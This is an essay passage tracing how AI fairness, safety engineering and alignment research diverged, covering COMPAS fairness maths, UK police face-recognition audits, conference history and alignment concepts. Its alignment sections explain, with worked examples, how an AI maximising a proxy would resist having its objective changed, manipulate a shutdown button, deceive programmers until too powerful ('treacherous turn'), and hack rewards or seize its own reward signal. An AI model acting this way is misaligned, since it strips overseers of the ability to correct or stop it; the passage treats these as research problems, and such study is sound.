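In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. Because PPV is the correct share of all flags, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

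FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Because the PPV is 0.7, those 350 are 70% of all flags, and the tool also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 30%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them. It also flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of about 13%. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

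Equalising the false-positive rates would require giving up something else. To bring the first group's rate down to 13% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. If it missed no more than it does now, the PPV in that group would have to rise to about 0.84, and a high score would then imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. Raising the second group's rate to 30% is impossible at a PPV of 0.7, because the rate would reach only 18% even if the tool caught every reoffender in that group.

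By the same formula, most of the gap in false-positive rates in Broward County came from the difference in base rates. With the same PPV and FNR for White defendants as for Black defendants, COMPAS would have had a false-positive rate of about 27% for White defendants. The actual rates were 23% for White defendants and 45% for Black defendants.

Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, a tool with equal PPVs must have unequal false-positive or false-negative rates. A better algorithm cannot avoid this conflict, so somebody has to choose which equality matters more. The choice depends on values and on what the score is for. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge wants a score of 8 to mean the same for every defendant. A wrong high score from COMPAS could keep someone in jail, whereas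 one from the hospital algorithm would have assigned an extra nurse to a healthy patient.

The proof takes the base rates as given, but the community disputes those too. ProPublica, following Northpointe's definition, counted a new arrest as reoffending. Arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect policing. Spending was a similarly flawed measure of illness in the hospital model.

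Researchers on educational testing had already had a version of this argument. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that in 1971 Richard Darlington compared Cleary's definition of fairness with a rival one, based on how the share of each group that a test selected compared with the share that would succeed. He proved that the two definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers should deal with them openly. Work on mathematical definitions of fair testing then largely stopped, and Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of the definitions, later called the results disappointing because they had produced no agreed method. The newer field met the same problem in its first years, in Chouldechova's paper.

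### Making somebody answer

Because no statistic can settle what is fair, the community puts much of its effort into making choices visible and giving people a way to object. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining who collected the data and how, whom it covers, and what it is suitable for. The idea came from the data sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed similar documents for trained models, including performance figures for each group. If IBM had published such a card in 2017, customers would have seen the 34.7% error rate without an outside audit.

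Documents help only if somebody is responsible for acting on them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues proposed that companies audit a system at every stage before release and record who decided what. One of their tools, borrowed from safety engineering, is a worksheet on which engineers list each way a component could fail and the consequences.

The person affected also needs a way to contest the result, and COMPAS gave defendants little means to do so. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the scores were based on 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records, but that Northpointe kept the calculation secret as proprietary. Defendants could correct a wrong answer but could not find out how much it had affected their score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court still allowed judges to use the scores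 if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and did not let the score decide the sentence.

The community has published much more on fair treatment than on accountability. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted the papers from the conference's first four years by topic and found fairness in 69% of them and accountability in 26%. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few examined whether the procedure itself was fair. The accountability papers concentrated on auditing tools and industry standards and rarely covered regulation or enforcement. Of 75 papers that used ready-made datasets, 13 used the COMPAS data, which contain arrest records from a Florida county, even though researchers in the field doubted what those records measured.

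### Police face searches, 2019 to 2026

Audits of face recognition since *Gender Shades* have mostly examined *identification*, in which software searches a database for the person in a picture. Their results vary widely by product. ID Tech Wire reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that searches were more likely to return false matches for African American women than for other groups. It also reports that a 2023 British test of a product called NeoFace found no statistically significant difference between groups at the settings London's police used.

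After running the NeoFace test, Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested a different product, which all UK police forces use to search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the test database, so any match was wrong. NPL could set how similar two faces had to be for the software to report a match. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

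At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. It identified 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. The two kinds of error also affect different people. A false match puts suspicion on someone whose custody photograph is in the database and who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

The NPL's figures describe an old version of Cognitec's facial recognition software. The company told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). That is a fair technical reply, but it raises the accountability question of why the police were still using the old version.

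In December 2025, Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported, from documents it saw with the Guardian, that officials had known for more than a year that the technology was biased. Police forces had successfully argued for reversing a measure to address the bias because the measure produced fewer leads. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, heard nothing until the week before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing. The measurements had revealed the bias, but the people who had them chose the biased setting without telling the public.

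The government defended the system by saying that people check every match. Its *Summary* (2025) of the results says that a trained operator and then an investigator must compare the faces, and that officers must find other evidence before they act. It also says that the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police inspectorate examined the human checks and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on one. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to flag ethnic minority people wrongly. Human review was a weaker safeguard in practice than the official procedure suggested,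 as it was when doctors reviewed the hospital algorithm's borderline cases.

### A word the community seldom used

Before about 2023, members of this community seldom called their work "safety", though they did discuss harm in their papers under other headings. When Laufer and colleagues asked people connected with FAccT which values the field should adopt beyond the three in its name, the answers included "safety" and "harm prevention". This survey is weak evidence on its own, because only 60 of the 918 people contacted took part, 36 of them answered that question, and the question asked for additions.

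People who worked on standards used the term similarly. In *AI at work*, a German study of workplace AI, Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) treat safety and discrimination as separate risks. They refer to IEC 61508 for safety problems, such as a robot injuring a worker's eye, but find few standards for discrimination, such as software misjudging a job applicant.

The exceptions were mostly researchers who knew safety engineering. At a workshop in 2020, Raji and Roel Dobbe presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which took its title from a well-known alignment paper. They used real incidents to argue that the usual view of safety failures, in which a system departs from its designer's intentions, left out many of the ways systems fail once people and institutions use them. Dobbe brought Leveson's system safety to FAccT itself in 2022.

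More members of this group began calling their work "safety" in 2023, when politicians and AI companies had begun to use the word constantly. In July of that year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in the journal *Science*. They argued that technical work alone could not make AI safe, and that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms count. That October, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" way of evaluating the safety of generative AI, which examined how people use a system and how it affects society, as well as what the model can do. These writers thought that giving up the word would let others decide what it covered.

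In November 2022 Timnit Gebru published an article in *Wired* whose title called the "AI safety" promoted by effective altruists a "dangerous brand". Effective altruism is a movement that funds much alignment research. Like other critics, Gebru objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and Émile Torres argued more specifically that nobody can properly test a system for safety unless it has a defined purpose, and that companies promising "safe" general intelligence use the word to escape accountability.

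The first part of that objection is an engineer's argument. It requires a stated use, as IEC 61508 does, and Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Gebru rejected the alignment community's use of the word "safety" but was willing to use it in the engineers' sense. A few prominent texts can't show how many members took each side, and the older habit of speaking of fairness and safety as separate things has survived the dispute. When the British government announced a watchdog for police face recognition in November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised that officers would use the technology "fairly and safely".

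## Safety as control of advanced AI

Alignment researchers study AI systems that might resist being replaced, unlike the Home Office's face-matching algorithm. They mainly worry that a capable system will pursue a goal other than the one people intended, and will then act to stop people from correcting it.

### When a proxy stops working

The first half of that worry is about proxies, such as the hospital algorithm's spending target. The true objective, U, measures how good an outcome is by the designers' own standards. The proxy, R, is the score they program the system to maximise. The system picks the available action with the highest R. This goes wrong when R and U rise together over the actions the designers have seen but diverge over actions they have not.

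*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then use far too much, or pour the bleach down the drain.

For example, suppose that using *b* litres of bleach a day earns a reward of R = *b*, while the true value of the day's work is U = 6*b* − *b*², because bleach cleans the office but too much ruins it.

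| Bleach used (litres a day) | Proxy R | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | −16 |
| 10 | 10 | −40 |

A designer who tested the robot with up to three litres would see R and U rise together and might conclude that the proxy was sound. A robot with a two-litre tank would use two litres, for a true value of 8 out of a possible 9. With a ten-litre tank and the same objective, it would use all ten, and U would fall to −40. Giving the robot more options can never lower the highest R it can reach, but it can lower the U that comes with it. Amodei and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

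The second half of the worry is that the robot might resist correction. Suppose the programmers notice the damage and decide to replace R with U when the robot has 100 days of work left. After the change it would use three litres a day, for a total score of 300 under R. Without the change it would score 1,000. If the robot could block the change by giving up one day's work, it would score 990, so it would do so. This is true even if the robot understands that its programmers meant U, because it still ranks its options by R.

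Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, make this argument for agents that maximise almost any objective. They add that such an agent has an incentive to deceive its programmers. It could behave as they wish until it is too powerful for them to correct, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, foresees the correction and can prevent it. Soares and colleagues accepted that people could simply stop and modify the AI systems of their day.

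### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system must let them alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate them. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

The researchers studied the simplest case, a button that tells the system to shut down. The obvious design rewards the system for its work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the reward for shutting down can be too low or too high.

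To see why, suppose a robot expects 1,000 points from its work and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. It can change that chance to 10% or 90% by giving up 10 points' worth of work. The table shows the points it can expect from each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 891 | 99 |
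| 1,000 | 1,000 | 991 | 999 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,091 | 1,899 |

If the robot gets no reward for shutting down, it does best by keeping people away from the button, whereas a reward of 2,000 makes it do best by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only when the reward for shutting down balances the reward for continuing to work. But then it gains nothing from a working button, so it has no reason to spend even one point on repairing a broken one. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

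Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested a different approach in slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his proposal, the robot does not know the true human objective and has to learn about it. A person will switch the robot off only if that serves the human objective, so the robot does better by allowing the shutdown.

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty was enough. In their example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and tries to find out, but still resists anyone who wants to stop it drugging people. The disagreement depends on what the system is uncertain about, since Russell's robot is uncertain about the whole human objective, while the drugging system is certain about the part its programmers got wrong.

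### How "friendly AI" became "alignment"

Soares, Fallenstein and their co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, a non-profit in California that had already used several names for the problem. MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The word "Friendly" described how the AI behaves and did not imply human feelings of friendship. He also wanted solutions that would keep working however intelligent the AI became, which ruled out relying on its ignorance or on force.

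In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox took the word "safety" from engineering and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI with roughly human abilities or better. They complained that papers in the field of "machine ethics" mostly argued over which school of moral philosophy to build into machines. They wanted an applied science of making the machines safe, which they named "AI Safety Engineering". They also wrote of "AI safety research" as something that already existed, so they were not claiming to have invented the phrase "AI safety".

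They took their methods mostly from computer security and mathematical proof. They discussed sealing an AI inside isolated hardware and asking it only questions whose answers people could check. For example, a scientist with two possible cancer cures, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the AI could not use it to introduce something harmful, because people had developed both cures. The longer-term goal was a mechanism that would still work after an AI had redesigned itself thousands of times. The proposals contained no failure rates or safety integrity levels, which a chemical industry engineer would have expected in work on safety.

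In August 2014, MIRI (2014) was still using the engineers' term, presenting its work as groundwork for AGI safety engineering. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought these ideas to a much larger audience and called the task of keeping advanced AI in check the "control problem". People at MIRI thought "control" sounded adversarial, as if the machine were bound to start out hostile. In October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced *Corrigibility*, which was to appear at a workshop on AI and ethics.

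The next change of name came in MIRI's draft research plan, which used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a MIRI insider in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined?* The insider recalls that Russell had suggested the word, and that MIRI avoided his phrase "value alignment" so that people wouldn't think teaching machines human values was the whole problem. Another participant asked Russell, who said that he had not coined the name. The dates of the drafts are more reliable evidence than these recollections about the word's origin.

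Russell was certainly using the term. A participant in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, another online discussion, found "the value alignment problem" in an essay he published in November 2014, and "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 paper. In a piece for Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays, Russell wrote that the subject mattered because AI researchers had worked on making machines better at maximising whatever objective people gave them, and had treated a bad objective as somebody else's fault.

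In MIRI's finished plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The new term spread over the next few years. The researcher Paul Christiano renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* between 2016 and 2018, and in 2018 a newsletter and a web forum also took the name.

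Some people preferred the term "alignment" because "safety" had become too broad. The person who started a discussion of the two terms understood "alignment" as a way to separate existential risk from the other ethical and security problems that people now called "AI safety". A college teacher replied that "safety" was far clearer to students new to the subject.

### Superintelligence in machine-learning terms

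In 2016 many AI researchers still did not want to discuss superintelligence. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Olah (2016) announced *Concrete Problems* in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He conceded that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and said that it needed to be grounded in real machine-learning research.

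Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used the word "accidents" for unintended harm caused by the poor design of an AI system. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it causes harm that nobody expected. The researchers sorted accidents by where the fault lies and illustrated each kind with a cleaning robot.

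| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do | One approach to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | Penalise changes that would not have happened without the robot |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Plant a fake loophole and watch whether the robot uses it |
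| Scalable oversight | The right objective costs too much to check often | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | Learn which cheap signals predict a careful human verdict |
| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket | Let it practise in simulation first |
| Distributional shift | The robot meets conditions unlike its training | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Detect unfamiliar conditions and then act cautiously or ask |

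Many of the approaches have their own problems. A robot penalised for every change to its surroundings will also try to stop other people from changing them. Comparing its actions with doing nothing is better, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another approach is to penalise a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure would count a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice, and therefore as almost no influence. A crude penalty could even lead the robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

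Reward hacking had already occurred in some real programs. Game-playing programs had found glitches that let them win. In a 2002 experiment, a program that designed circuits by trial and error was supposed to produce an oscillator, which makes its own regular signal. Instead it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. *Corrigibility* and MIRI's research plan both use this experiment as a small example of what a superintelligent machine might do, while Amodei and colleagues use it as an example of a fault that programmers could study straight away.

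"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats other ideas from the superintelligence debate in the same way. It lists "wireheading", in which a system seizes control of its own reward, as one of six ways reward hacking can arise. Its example is a program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score in a board game. It adds that if a human hands out the reward, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper discusses this alarming possibility alongside buffer overflows and faulty sensors. It argues that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion vague. It still expects the problems to become more important as systems become more autonomous and work in more complicated settings.

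Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but listed these as related problems, separate from accidents. They praised engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning. The hospital algorithm was both an accident by their definition and a case of racial discrimination, which shows how hard it is to separate accidents from fairness.

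### Definitions after 2016

Later writers disagreed about how much "AI safety" covers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the field as the study of long-term risks from AGI. It also calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark, although that paper deliberately set such scenarios aside. By contrast, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* includes every danger or harmful effect that may be associated with AI.

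In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues took a middle course by dividing the field into robustness (withstanding unusual or hostile conditions), monitoring (detecting hazards), alignment, and the safety of the wider systems around a model, including defence against cyberattacks. This makes alignment one part of safety, so the two words are no longer interchangeable. Two of the four, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also helped write *Concrete Problems*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the later paper as wider in scope.

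Meanwhile, the meaning of "alignment" was narrowing. In 2014, an "aligned" system meant one that pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators". In 2018, Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that meets his definition can still cause harm by misunderstanding its operator or by helping an operator with bad intentions. This left the original aim without a short name. A participant in the online discussion *Don't call it AI alignment* suggested calling it "AGI existential safety" and keeping "alignment" for the technical part.

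The big AI companies have tended to define safety broadly and concentrate on part of it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which lists four sources of severe harm: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and problems that arise when many people and systems interact. Its technical plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes, the kind of failure that safety engineers study most, to ordinary safety practices such as testing, which it says should deal with much of the risk. OpenAI's 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, groups the risks into misuse, misaligned AI and disruption to society.

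### What counts as a result in 2026

Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could ever be enough for a system smarter than people. They wanted a formal understanding of why such a system would behave well in situations its programmers had never imagined, just as the theory of search trees explains what a chess program is doing. Most safety results in 2026 come instead from researchers changing how they train an existing model, measuring how often it misbehaves, and checking whether the improvement carries over to situations unlike the training.

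*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. The researchers worked with older versions of Claude, the company's language model. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the model's behaviour in separate audits.

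The second finding is a reason for caution about the field's methods, because a model can score well on a test merely by having learned that test. The first is stronger evidence, since giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. A safety engineer would still ask how many trials produced the figure of "about zero". A few thousand trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, but not one in a million.

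### Capability as a source of danger

Safety engineers usually see a more capable component as an improvement. A better pedestrian detector makes a car safer, and a hazard depends on how people use a system. The ethics community also looks at how people use systems. Critics who oppose police use of face recognition even when it is accurate object to the power it gives the police, and they don't expect the software to act on its own.

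Alignment researchers agree that better learning prevents some accidents. A cleaning robot that understood offices as well as factories would not bring in the wrong chemicals. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With such an objective, more capability makes things worse, as the ten-litre tank did, and gives the system more ways to prevent a correction. Soares and Fallenstein add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using.

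Yampolskiy and Fox argue that even a truly intelligent system would not replace a foolish goal, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. They compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want to kill anyone and would foresee what the pill would make him do. This argument holds if the system has a stable goal and chooses its actions to reach it. It is less clear that today's language models fit that description. Their developers train them to produce certain kinds of behaviour and do not write a goal into them, so researchers have to find out by experiment how consistently a model pursues anything.

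Yampolskiy and Fox considered research on narrow tasks, such as sorting mail, harmless, but called research on AGI unethical unless careful safety design came first. They proposed review boards, like those for medical experiments, that could restrict or even ban a project if it might lead to general intelligence. Engineers and ethicists would not have reached this conclusion by their own methods. An assessor working from IEC 61508 would have nothing to examine because the project would not yet have a stated use, and a fairness auditor would have no decisions to compare.

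## How workshops and conferences sorted people

The three communities also grew apart through their workshops and conferences. Organisers usually start with a call for papers that lists the topics they want, and a programme committee then chooses among the submissions. Later researchers cite the accepted papers, and students who need publications learn to write the kind of paper the committee likes. After a few years, a loose interest can become a field with its own classic papers and career paths.

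### Three meetings in six weeks

On 12 December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran FATML, a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, at the NIPS (now NeurIPS) conference in Montreal, a leading machine-learning conference. Earlier that year President Obama had called for a 90-day review of "big data", and the resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents it as a response to the report's call for technical expertise to counter discrimination. The organisers asked how to remove bias from a classifier without losing accuracy, which mathematical definitions of fairness were meaningful, and how to test whether an existing system complied with a policy.

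The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who spoke on the closing panel, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Lawyers and policy people attended, as well as computer scientists. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with fake Google users who differed only in gender, in which the "men" saw far more advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000, though most of the advertisements were really for career coaching. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everybody. Two other speakers had worked with civil-rights groups in Washington.

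Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to organise the meeting and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence* by CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a talk without the speaker's permission, so that people would speak candidly. The public heard about the meeting only afterwards. The guests included Elon Musk, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong.

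The meeting produced a list of research priorities and an open letter that thousands of people later signed. At the end of the year, the Future of Life Institute wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before the conference. This was the organiser's own judgement, and it left out the people who had met in Montreal shortly before the conference to discuss harm from machine learning under another name.

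Barocas and Hardt's meeting attracted people who already worked on discrimination, many of them early in their careers or outside computer science. The Puerto Rico organisers instead chose influential guests and tried to persuade them that the subject was respectable.

The third meeting was the "AI and Ethics" workshop that had accepted *Corrigibility*, held on 25 January 2015 in Austin at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The proceedings, listed in dblp's *AAAI Workshop*, mixed work by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson on ethical behaviour in autonomous systems with work by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how artificial agents select values. Workshops in 2016 had the same mixture. Stuart Russell co-edited the papers of that year's AAAI workshop, which included "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals"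 and "Human-Like Morality and Ethics for Robots", according to RankDBLP. In July, at a workshop listed in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Nate Soares spoke on teaching machines human values straight after Toby Walsh had argued that the singularity might never be near.

Alignment researchers published some of their early work at workshops and conferences on ethics. The ethicists they met there were mostly philosophers, lawyers and specialists in machine ethics. Researchers who studied discrimination had their own workshop by then, so they had less reason to attend.

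### Two conferences in one month

In February 2018 both groups moved from workshops to full conferences. AIES opened in New Orleans on 1 February. The FATML organisers' successor event, then called FAT*, opened in New York on 23 February.

The founders of AIES wanted the conference to include everybody. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced it that September. The call for papers, reproduced in PhilEvents' *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed "value alignment", "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" as well as fairness, law and jobs. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018) names the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors, alongside IBM and the accountancy firm PwC. More than 300 people registered, and the event sold out, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial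 Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

FAT* had a narrower subject and a wider range of disciplines. In their press release, the organisers said they expected over 450 people at New York University's law school. A committee of 46 chose 17 papers. One of the two prizes went to a mathematical paper on how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. The other went to a case study by Chouldechova and colleagues of software that helps child-protection staff in Pennsylvania screen telephone reports. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

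Some people who attended had doubts from the start. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, Benthall praised the conference but complained that its well-meaning participants were looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He writes that Buolamwini and Gebru proudly told the audience that some of the companies in their *Gender Shades* study had improved their software. Part of the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance. Benthall wanted the conference to add a "J" to its name, for justice.

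Four years later, Laufer and colleagues found the effects of that early selection in the citations. They took the papers from the first four conferences, added every paper that cited them or that they cited, and used a program to find clusters of papers that mostly cited one another. Because the citation records were incomplete, they also checked a second database. The ten largest clusters covered subjects such as fairness in machine learning, explanation, privacy, and bias in computer vision, and none was about safety or alignment. Hardt was the first author of the most-cited paper in the fairness cluster, and *Gender Shades* was the most-cited paper in the vision cluster.

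The survey also asked FAccT members what was wrong with the field. Few answered, but several of those who did called FAccT insular and said it had too little contact with the people whom algorithms affect. Others described a split between technical researchers, social scientists and activists, and one had heard colleagues speak of engineers "with true disdain". None of the 54 who gave their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Respondents also worried that joining FAccT might be risky for junior researchers, and that a separate conference would isolate people concerned with values from the rest of computer science. But respondents rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 on average for exposing them to other disciplines. FAccT seems to have mixed lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists fairly well, as long as they were interested in the same kinds of harm.

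AIES grew even faster after a slow start. AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025) shows that submissions stayed between 162 and 278 a year until 2023, then rose to 468 in 2024 and 748 in 2025. Only one of the eleven sessions of talks and discussions in 2025, "Alignment with Whom?", had "alignment" in its title. Most of the others dealt with subjects such as bias, power, human rights and work. The 2026 call for papers, in AlgoSoc's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), still invited work on "control, alignment, and scalable oversight". The organisers had never excluded alignment researchers, but by the 2020s those researchers could submit their work elsewhere.

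### A field that published on forums

Newcomers to alignment often started outside conferences, on web forums, mainly LessWrong, and took career advice from organisations linked to effective altruism. They judged how urgent the work was from forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Prize competitions served some of the same purposes as conferences, since sponsors set the question and judges picked the best answers, but entrants did not need a university post or a publication record.

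To join the AI Alignment Forum, a writer has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The forum's members judge a person's record, whereas a programme committee judges one paper at a time, often without knowing who wrote it.

The Transformer article is the fullest account of a debate about this system that ran through 2025 and 2026. Its criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to,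 didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

Transformer's examples suggest how this harms research. One is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Researchers who study language software complain that newcomers to this work ignore the established conferences and reinvent old methods. Another is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. A group of critics compared this research with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw more language in the apes' signs than was there. The critics point out that much of the scheming research comes from a small, overlapping set of people who already expect dangerous AI soon. The critics themselves take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

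The defence of skipping peer review is mainly speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post their papers online before review. This avoids the delay but doesn't resolve the complaint about who reads the work, since researchers can post a paper immediately and still ask strangers to criticise it.

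Later contributions discussed how the community relates to the public. One reader replied to Transformer that people who mostly talk to each other never learn to explain themselves to anyone else. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the community had raised the alarm about extinction without first building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

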